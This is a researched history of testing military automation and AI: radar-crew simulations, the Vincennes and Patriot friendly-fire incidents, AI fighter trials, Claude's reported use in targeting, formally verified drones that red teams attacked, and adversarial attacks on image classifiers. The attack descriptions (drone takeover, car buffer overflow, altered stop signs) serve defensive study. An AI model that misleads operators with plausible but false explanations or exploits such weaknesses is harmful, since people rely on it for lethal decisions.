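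By 2010 American policy required missile defences to be "proven" through extensive testing, and also adaptable to unexpected threats. Slayton argues in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that field tests are not enough to make such defences trustworthy. The two requirements also conflict, because each change made to meet a new threat produces a version that nobody has tested. Even use in war does not remove every fault. American forces had used the Patriot system in the Gulf War of 1991, yet according to R&D World, software bugs led to two friendly-fire incidents involving it in Iraq in 2003.

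## Human-machine teaming from air defence consoles to AI fighter pilots

The Patriot failures in 2003 stemmed partly from software and partly from soldiers' decisions about whether to believe their screens. Human-machine teaming is the division of work between people and machines, including how far people trust the machine and can correct it. The American armed forces were paying for experiments on it before the first SAGE centre opened.

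### RAND's simulated radar station

In the early 1950s, analysts predicting a weapon system's performance usually allowed for its operators with a "degradation factor". For example, a factor of 0.8 would lower the estimated share of bombers that a defence would stop from 50 to 40 per cent. The RAND Corporation's psychologists wanted to study the operators themselves. Their main idea, as Chapman (1957) explains in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, was that people look for better ways to reach a goal, so a crew that knows how far it has fallen short may correct its own methods.

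The psychologists built a replica of the Tacoma, Washington, air defence centre in a former pool hall in Santa Monica. IBM machines calculated the aircraft's positions in advance and printed them for mock radar screens. The crew had to pick out possible bombers among ordinary traffic and send fighters to meet them. When a fighter reached a bomber, the staff worked out the result by hand.

*The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, describes four runs. The first, in 1952, used 28 college students, who did so well that the Air Force agreed to supply military crews for the next one. In early 1953 a military crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks, while the staff periodically made the problems harder. The fourth run, in 1954, was mainly a course for officers whose units were about to receive the training.

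The crews learned to handle several times as much traffic as they could at the start. According to Chapman, they did it by learning which information to ignore and by taking shortcuts in their procedures. He credited realistic practice and feedback on their performance, but every crew had both, so the experiments could not show how much each contributed. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account, adds that the psychologists had to intervene constantly to keep the simulation going, which made it hard for them to observe it as outsiders.

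The shortcuts also complicate verification. A crew that invents its own methods no longer follows the procedures the system's designers specified, so a test of the crew reveals little about the design. And a crew that has learned to ignore certain tracks may miss a bomber that looks like one of them.

Impressed, the Air Force gave RAND $1.2 million in August 1953 to install the training in southern California and test it there. In its first field test, the equipment proved unsuitable without changes, but the Air Force approved a plan for 152 sites in October 1954. The equipment passed its second test in August 1955. The RAND group had begun with fewer than six people. By late 1956 it employed at least 800, many of them working on SAGE's programs, and it soon became a separate company, the System Development Corporation. Marzocco notes that SAGE increased both the number of personnel needed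 and the skill required of each. A single direction centre needed more than 100 officers and airmen for air defence work.

### Licklider's division of labour

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought that people in some large control systems were only doing the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed a closer partnership in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the computer's contributions, while the computer did the routine work between decisions. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs, though he admitted that one person was an inadequate sample.

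Licklider also wanted people to deal with very unlikely situations, because there are so many of them that one or another will often occur. If 1,000 things could go wrong on a mission, each independently with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10 per cent.

This arrangement gives people the difficult job of noticing that a situation is unusual while the computer continues to treat it as normal. Licklider reported no experiment on whether they could do it. In 1962 he went to ARPA to run its new computing office, which funded time-sharing, one of the prerequisites in his paper. Time-sharing gave people faster answers, but it did not make a computer's mistakes easier to notice.

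### An electronic crew member

In 1983 DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, began Strategic Computing, a large programme of computing research. One of its projects, run with the Air Force, was a set of programs to help fighter pilots make decisions. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes two programs that assessed the situation and the state of the aircraft, two that made plans, and one that managed communication with the pilot. The designers did not want to interrupt a pilot in combat with questions, so the software inferred what the pilot was trying to do by comparing the pilot's actions with a chart of possible plans and goals.

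According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, disliked tying research to specific applications such as this project, but they helped DARPA win a larger computing budget.

The Army later developed a similar assistant for helicopter crews. It estimated what the crew intended, chose which pages and symbols to display, and could reassign tasks. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* reports how pilots in full-mission simulations felt about these functions and how effective they found them. Such opinions are useful because pilots will switch off an assistant they dislike, but opinions are much weaker evidence about the assistant's mistakes. A pilot who never sees a symbol that the software wrongly removed from a crowded screen cannot report the error.

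Military researchers recognised the problem. A 1994 workshop of American and British specialists was subtitled "Can We Trust the Team?", and Taylor and Reising (1995) published its proceedings as *The Human-Electronic Crew*. By then the Navy had had a disaster in which a crew believed something that the data on its computers contradicted.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the defence system that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had cited as a precedent for its own plans. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship.

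An operator reported a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14. Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains these differences:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
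|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | A code that civilian aircraft also use | A military code linked to F-14s |

The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". They added that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which still required human judgement.

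The transponder error probably came from a separate device, which its operator had aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas. The device did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another possible cause. The computer had first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 to match the one used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and reassigned 4474 to a distant American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

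The investigators' timeline gives this explanation some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected 4474, the number of an aircraft that was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines confusion over the numbers as a possible cause. If it was a cause, Aegis could work as designed and still mislead its crew, because the design let the computer reassign a number that people were still using.

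The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. The officer advising him on air defence could have read it from his own console, but relied on colleagues who were shouting that the aircraft was descending. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats.

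The captain of the Sides correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but he did not report this because he trusted Aegis to give the Vincennes a better picture. The Vincennes crew, however, overlooked correct data from Aegis.

The official inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. He also thought the false altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. General George Crist, who led U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on, but the defense secretary withdrew the letter.

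Crowe recommended studying a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crist wanted to use battle simulations to measure how overload and stress affect people. Thirty-six years earlier, RAND had built a laboratory to study overloaded air defence crews.

### The Patriot incidents

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The computer had misclassified the aircraft, and the soldiers acted on that classification.

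The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its programmers had used very broad criteria, based on missiles available anywhere in the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards an air base. The program arguably followed its specification, which was to classify anything that met the criteria as a missile. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

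Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that the aircraft is friendly, had also failed, and that the Patriot rules of engagement were not robust enough. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed to be working when the Tornado's crew used it. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed crew training and the battery's autonomous operation among the causes, with "autonomous" meaning that the battery was working apart from the wider network, rather than without people. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the soldiers had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

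In April another Patriot killed a U.S. Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The AI Incident Database's page for The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) summarises the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the Patriot's radar.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called the Patriot a "substantial success". Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports the Board's finding that Patriots had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. But according to SpaceNews, the Board thought commanders had given the system too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine data from different sensors. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's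 *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

### Measuring whether trust is deserved

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did, or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Telling crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado but would have been bad advice on the Vincennes. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, in which people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies.

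Researchers can measure people's trust in a machine by asking how much they trust it, counting how often they accept its advice, or recording how often they look away from other work to check it. None of these methods shows whether the trust is deserved, which testers can judge only by knowing when the machine is wrong and recording what people do then.

Suppose a computer identifies 1,000 aircraft, 950 of them correctly. One crew accepts every answer, while another checks them, wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of the correct answers and correcting 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

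| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 950 |
| Checks | 931 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 961 |

The crews' overall scores differ by only about one percentage point, although one crew corrects most of the computer's mistakes and the other corrects none. The crew that accepts everything will probably be faster, so a trial that measured speed and acceptance would favour it.

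Better computers make this harder to test. If the computer is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases will contain about one error, which reveals almost nothing about the crew. Testers can insert false answers, but if they insert many, the crew will become more suspicious than in ordinary service. A realistic test has to hide a few errors in long periods of normal work, which is expensive.

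### AI in the cockpit

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfights, close combat between fighters, to study how pilots might come to trust AI. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. It had exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide. The result showed great skill in a simulator, but because the pilot flew against the program, the contest did not test how the two would work together.

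The programme studied trust separately, in a small jet at the University of Iowa. A pilot in the back seat worked on a battle management task while the AI appeared to fly, though a pilot in the front seat was actually carrying out its commands. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical reactions, and researchers compared the time spent on the task with the time spent looking outside to check the flying. This method is better than a questionnaire because people may not know how much they trust something. But a pilot who never looked outside would appear to trust the AI completely, even if it was about to make a mistake.

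DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* credits "multi-million dollar investments" for the modifications. In 2023 and 2024, AI flew the aircraft in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, while safety pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the lessons applied to any task "you could give to an autonomous system". That is plausible for methods of testing software in flight but doubtful for trust, since a safety pilot who only has to watch the AI is much better placed to catch an error than a pilot busy with a battle.

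In 2025 students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on AI that could evade incoming missiles. Aerospace America reports that they wanted to know whether skills learned in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to real flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes monitoring software that compares the AI's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. The software could warn a pilot who was looking elsewhere, but it may miss a mistake that the AI also made in simulation.

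In tests announced in August 2026, the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 trainer in eight flights. The AI used live data from an infrared sensor instead of simulated targets, according to Air Data News' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-controlled fighter intercepts using live sensor data*. This was a significant advance, but an AI that failed one intercept in ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing 27 in a row.

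Lockheed Martin (2026) argues that delegating complex tasks to AI helps pilots survive by letting them focus more on tactical information. The Navy has similar hopes for groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In a demonstration that NAVAIR (2026) reported in January, software flew two target drones, and contractors supplied an interface for pilots. But delegation frees a pilot's attention only if the pilot checks the AI less. Counting intercepts cannot show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, but testers could find out by having the AI sometimes choose the wrong target while the pilot is busy.

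### Language models and targets

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. The rate alone does not show how carefully people checked each target, because 50 teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each. Better evidence would be how many proposed targets reviewers rejected and how many accepted targets were wrong. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but White's death shows that people can approve a mistake.

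Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage operators to defer to a model too readily. They also expect operators to bypass a model if nobody has established how it fails. Armed forces therefore have a self-interested reason to measure how well people catch a model's errors, since operators may kill their own side if they trust it too much and will make little use of it if they trust it too little.

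Even so, most of the trials from RAND onwards measured how much a team could do, how pilots felt about a machine or how well the machine performed. The sponsors' fears partly explain this. Air defence crews worried most about an attacker getting through, and the passengers on Flight 655 were not the Navy's own people. But Patriot missiles killed American and British airmen, whom the sponsors had strong reason to protect. The difficulty of testing is probably a better explanation in that case, because every exercise shows how fast a crew works, but its ability to catch a rare error may not become clear until someone has died.

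## DARPA's formally verified drone and helicopter

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries fired by mistake, but they were in control of their weapons. An uncrewed aircraft receives its orders by radio, and an enemy who breaks into its software may be able to fly it. In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal verification could prevent this.

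Research on cars had already shown how an attack might happen. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts that in 2011 the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage replaced all the software in a car without touching the car. One of their four methods used a song that played perfectly on a PC. On the car's CD player, extra data in the file overflowed the memory reserved for it, which let the researchers run their own instructions.

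HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy could use the same attack against many vehicles at once. Its managers assumed that attackers would know everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the vehicle. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

### Two aircraft and their attackers

The programme's aircraft team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Researchers tried their methods on the quadcopter first, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

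A red team first attacked both aircraft in their original state, with six weeks and unrestricted access, including to the documentation and source code. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over. They broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

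Fisher and her co-managers thought the quadcopter's maker had probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out. That priority is sensible for a hobbyist, who mainly fears that the drone will stop responding and fly away. DARPA feared that an enemy would take control of a drone, so it paid engineers to check that the quadcopter kept intruders out.

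The engineers started from two assumptions. The first was that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. The second assumption was that an enemy can always jam the radio, so nobody can guarantee that every command will arrive.

By the end of the first phase, the team had proved three properties of the quadcopter's software:

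- It is memory-safe, which rules out overflows like the one in the CD player.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks proof of an authorised sender.
- Every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the drone eventually takes effect in the motor controller.

A drone that ignored all messages would satisfy the second property, so the third is necessary too. The two properties together resemble the two halves of the rule for the badge-operated door. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a drone could satisfy both and still act on a command to climb too late to avoid hitting a hill.

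### The seL4 kernel

The mission computers on both aircraft ran seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel reduced to the functions that need full control of the machine. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre funded mainly by the Australian government, completed the first proof of seL4's code in 2009. It was the first code proof of a general-purpose kernel. The American armed forces had wanted such a proof since the 1970s, but the funding came largely from a civilian research budget.

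Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 and CompCert, two existing pieces of verified software, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. CompCert is a compiler from INRIA, France's national computing research institute. Civilian institutes had already shown that code proof was feasible when DARPA paid to apply it to military vehicles. This counts against the idea that military money determined what researchers could prove, though seL4's confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, which came from earlier American work on keeping secrets.

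The central seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, so seL4 has both a code proof and a design proof. The team also proved that the machine instructions match the C code. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which had remained a weak point in the Air Force's checks on nuclear software.

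A program running on seL4 can use a device, a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and lists what the program may do with it. Suppose a camera program holds only one capability, which lets it send messages to a decryption program. An attacker who controls the camera program can alter that program's data and fill the decryption program's message buffer, but cannot read the decryption keys or send anything to the motors.

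The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. Eleven person-years is within the range that Orange Book era estimates implied for a kernel of this size, so the work had not become much faster. HACMS saved effort mainly by reusing the kernel, which is open source, instead of repeating the proof. The kernel is also fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

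The proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware and how engineers configure the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains that the confidentiality proof covers hidden signals sent through the kernel's stored data but not those sent through timing. The developers had also proved the correctness of the software that sets up the system, but only for a precise model of it, not yet for its code.

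CompCert shows how much such assumptions can matter. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that random tests had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

A proof for one type of processor does not automatically apply to another. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, verified a version of seL4 for real-time systems on RISC-V processors in June 2026. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

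### Isolation, contracts and generated code

Each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The engineers put the camera software in its own partition of the mission computer, together with an ordinary copy of Linux that they expected to have flaws. They then argued as follows:

1. Only the decryption program has a connection to the flight computer.
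2. The kernel prevents any other program from creating one.
3. Every command that reaches the flight computer must therefore pass through the decryption program.
4. If that program forwards only authenticated commands, the flight computer receives no others.

Because the argument does not depend on what the camera software does, engineers can leave Linux unverified and focus on one small program, much as earlier designers had hoped to do with a security kernel.

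The engineers still had to show that the parts worked together. They described the aircraft's software in a language called AADL and gave each part a contract, which lists what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For example, the flight software may assume that all its commands are authentic, and the decryption program may guarantee this. A tool called AGREE tries to prove that the contracts together imply the property required of the whole system. If it fails, it produces a sequence of events that would violate the property. Boeing's helicopter follows a protocol that lets several ground stations share control, so one station might be allowed to steer the camera but not change the course. The engineers used AGREE to check that the helicopter would ignore a station that exceeded its permissions.

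AGREE checks the design, but somebody must still show that each part fulfils its contract. The team wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors by forbidding the operations that usually cause them. For example, every list in an Ivory program has a fixed length. Another tool, most of which had not been proved correct, generated the connecting code and the system's configuration from the AADL description so that the software would match the analysed design.

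According to DARPA, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", but only some of the new code had a proof that it behaved correctly. A program written in Ivory, for example, cannot overflow its memory but can still calculate the wrong altitude.

### The red team returns

The red team tested the aircraft again after each of the programme's three 18-month phases.

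| Phase | Attackers' starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before HACMS | Outside both original aircraft | Took control of both |
| 1 | Outside the rebuilt quadcopter, with six weeks and all the source code | Found no way in |
| 2 | As before, plus full control of the Linux partition on both aircraft | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not disrupt its flight or escape the partition on either aircraft |
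| 3 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device on the helicopter | Compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight |

The last of these tests included a flight near Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017. DARPA writes that its team was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots, but seL4's developers mention only one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. A safety pilot on this helicopter can switch off the autonomous functions, so a successful attack would not necessarily have caused a crash. The flight was still good evidence that the software worked on a real aircraft, and pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

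In its final report, the red team described the aircraft as resilient "against most forms of attack". It found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed. In 2021 DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON conference try to break into the quadcopter, and they failed too. DARPA's account omits how many people tried, how long they had and what access they were given, so this trial adds little evidence to the earlier ones.

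The HACMS results are stronger evidence than the failed attacks Schell distrusted, because the proofs also cover attacks nobody tried, and the red team could look for mistakes in the proofs' assumptions. But the comparison with the original aircraft exaggerates what proof contributed. The first quadcopter did not encrypt its communications, and the engineers added encryption, authentication and partitions along with the proofs. HACMS had no aircraft with the same protections and code that was carefully tested but not verified, and such an aircraft might also have survived six weeks of attacks.

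### Harmful orders in the correct format

Most of the code on the helicopter, counting Linux, remained unverified. Its flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Engineers accepted this because the mission computer separated the flight computer from the outside world. seL4's developers also acknowledge that the final step, from the kernel theorems to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument.

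Another gap follows from the assumption that authorised commands are legitimate. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) that HACMS did not consider harmful commands that are correctly formatted. Their examples come from two widely used drone autopilots. One lets an operator open the parachute while the drone is climbing, although its manual says not to. The other lets the nose pitch up or down at up to 1,800 degrees a second, although a rate of 221 is enough to cause a crash with certain other settings. An attacker who has taken over the ground station, or a disgruntled employee, could send such commands with valid credentials.

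Amorim and colleagues propose combining seL4's isolation with a monitor that checks each command against the drone's current state. HACMS had taken a step in this direction in its last phase by adding a geofence. The geofence keeps the aircraft inside a set area whatever the rest of its software does, but it would not stop a parachute from opening there.

Neither method checks whether the order itself is right. Suppose an authorised operator tells an armed drone to attack the wrong truck. The message is well-formed and authentic, so all three properties hold, and the third guarantees that the order takes effect. Specifying "the right truck" in logic would be very hard, but the reason Cofer's team gave for leaving such questions out was that engineers should not restrict a legitimate military user. This fits the hypothesis that sponsors' priorities influence what engineers check. The Air Force's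 checks on nuclear software also leave out whether an order is right.

### Making proof usable by ordinary engineers

HACMS relied heavily on specialists, and Fisher and her co-managers cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world. DARPA (2023) therefore announced a programme called PROVERS to develop tools for engineers without such training. It has three phases over 42 months, according to ExecutiveGov. DARPA's *PROVERS FAQ* (2023) allows unlimited expert help when teams demonstrate the tools in the first phase, but not in later ones. This is a sensible test, because engineers should be able to use the tools without their inventors' help.

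The defence company BAE Systems tried existing tools on its electronic warfare software. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* that the software's engineers were reluctant to learn a new language for writing specifications. One tool needed seven extra lines of explanation to verify a five-line loop that added the numbers from 0 to 9, some to show that the loop would end. The engineers also had no written requirements for individual functions, so there was often nothing to prove the code against.

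Tools that scan code without such explanations were easier to run but produced more than 160,000 warnings. Checking each for one minute would take an engineer about 16 months of full-time work. The tools also disagreed about a small program with several known bugs. Two reported nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three and the last gave 17. The tool with 17 warnings missed a memory leak that the one with three caught.

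The engineers were especially interested in parsers, which convert incoming data into a form a program can use. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* attributes roughly 80 per cent of publicly listed software vulnerabilities to parsing. An earlier DARPA programme, SafeDocs, had built tools for creating verified parsers, but BAE already had parsers, and Li and colleagues could find no tool that would check an existing one against a specification.

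Collins Aerospace leads another PROVERS team, which moved the mission software for a group of drones onto seL4. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the software ran unmodified and completed a surveillance mission in simulation. Only part of it ran on seL4, because support for several processor cores was unfinished. This move gives engineers control over what enters and leaves the software. But seL4's developers had warned that moving a system into one partition adds no security or reliability by itself, and that the benefits come from dividing it up afterwards.

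Collins is also using language models to write contracts from requirements in plain English. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* on a textbook example, the thermostat of an incubator for newborns. A general coding model worked for 33 minutes without finishing one block of contracts. After the team added rules drawn from worked examples and let the model correct its work using the proof tool's error messages, it produced more than 40 contracts and code that passed verification. The second run appears to have used a newer version of the model, so the rules may not explain all the improvement.

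Language models could remove much of the labour that made seL4 so expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes models already writing proofs for civilian software. But a proof tool can check only whether a program meets its formal specification. If one model misreads the English requirements and writes both the specification and the program, both may contain the same mistake, a risk that Autodin II also faced.

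### What the armed forces have adopted

Fisher and her co-managers hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that companies would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. The first official response was more modest. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods. Amorim and colleagues report that the quadcopter's autopilot never came into wide use.

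DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In a 2024 test on an Army off-road vehicle, attackers who had broken into the system could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. But *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), written for the Army, calls these successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed". It also repeats a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but the trials so far are too few to support that forecast.

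Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, a Pentagon talk from May 2026, counts more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's tools to military purchasing programmes. The talk does not name them or say how much of each system the tools cover, so the number does not show how much verified software is in service. A Senate committee has ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for wider use, and officials are considering five levels of evidence that a contract could require:

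| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats |

A project could start at the first level and move up as its needs and budget allowed, but an Orange Book product had to meet every requirement of a class to get that class's rating.

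DARPA is also paying for trials on equipment already in use. Its *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would apply the tools to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Each such project should last about 24 months, and Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* reports that red teams will attack a system before and after its engineers rebuild it. Shull wants to compare the tools' costs and benefits with those of other security methods, which HACMS did not do. The trials run until 2028. Shull says formal methods have spread so slowly partly because no clear policy rewards suppliers for using them.

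## DARPA's programmes for testing machine learning

A proof tool such as those in PROVERS needs a formal specification, but nobody can write one for much of what the armed forces want from machine learning. For example, if a program has to recognise tanks in photographs, the rule "a tank has tracks and a turret" would miss a tank under a camouflage net and include some self-propelled guns. Engineers instead collect thousands of photographs and label them by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match most of the labels. The labels give the right answers only for those photographs, and no document defines them for others.

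A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The program for the badge-operated door also had too many possible lists to test each one, but a proof could cover them all because the rule could be written in one line.

Mathematicians can still prove weaker properties of a trained program, such as local robustness. Let *f*(*x*) be the label the program gives to picture *x*. The program is locally robust at *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount ε. A program that labels a tank a school bus is locally robust at that picture if it gives every nearly identical picture the same label. The proof also doesn't cover a photograph of the same tank from behind, in which many pixels differ by a large amount.

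### Explanations, stickers and attacks

People can inspect a program's reasons instead of checking it against a specification. In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, researchers built programs that explained their answers, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that most influenced the label. If the program highlights the snow behind a tank instead of the tank, the user has a good reason to distrust it. In the programme's experiments, people generally preferred answers with explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on some tasks.

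An explanation can be convincing and still misrepresent how the program reached its answer. If the explanation highlights part of the input, a tester can check it by erasing that part and seeing whether the answer changes. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities, notes that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, not which internal mechanism caused the decision. It also warns that automatically generated explanations may read well but misdescribe how the system works, which could lead people to trust it too much.

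In 2019 DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that dealt with inputs an enemy has deliberately altered. DARPA's example was a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked against particular attacks that their designers had defined in advance. GARD's researchers built a testbed called Armory to try defences against known attacks and then vary the conditions. According to DARPA, Armory used a software library that had started outside the programme as a way for academics to share tools.

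Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that he also described a sticker that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. The programme was due to end that year. Despite the word "guaranteeing" in its name, it passed on defences and tests that could not guarantee robustness, because a defence that survives every attack in a testbed may still fail against a new one.

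The tools also left a gap between laboratory testing and battlefield use. In 2025 DARPA was starting Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because, according to the programme's manager, nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already in military use. Researchers had usually tested attacks under well-controlled conditions, and DARPA concluded that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

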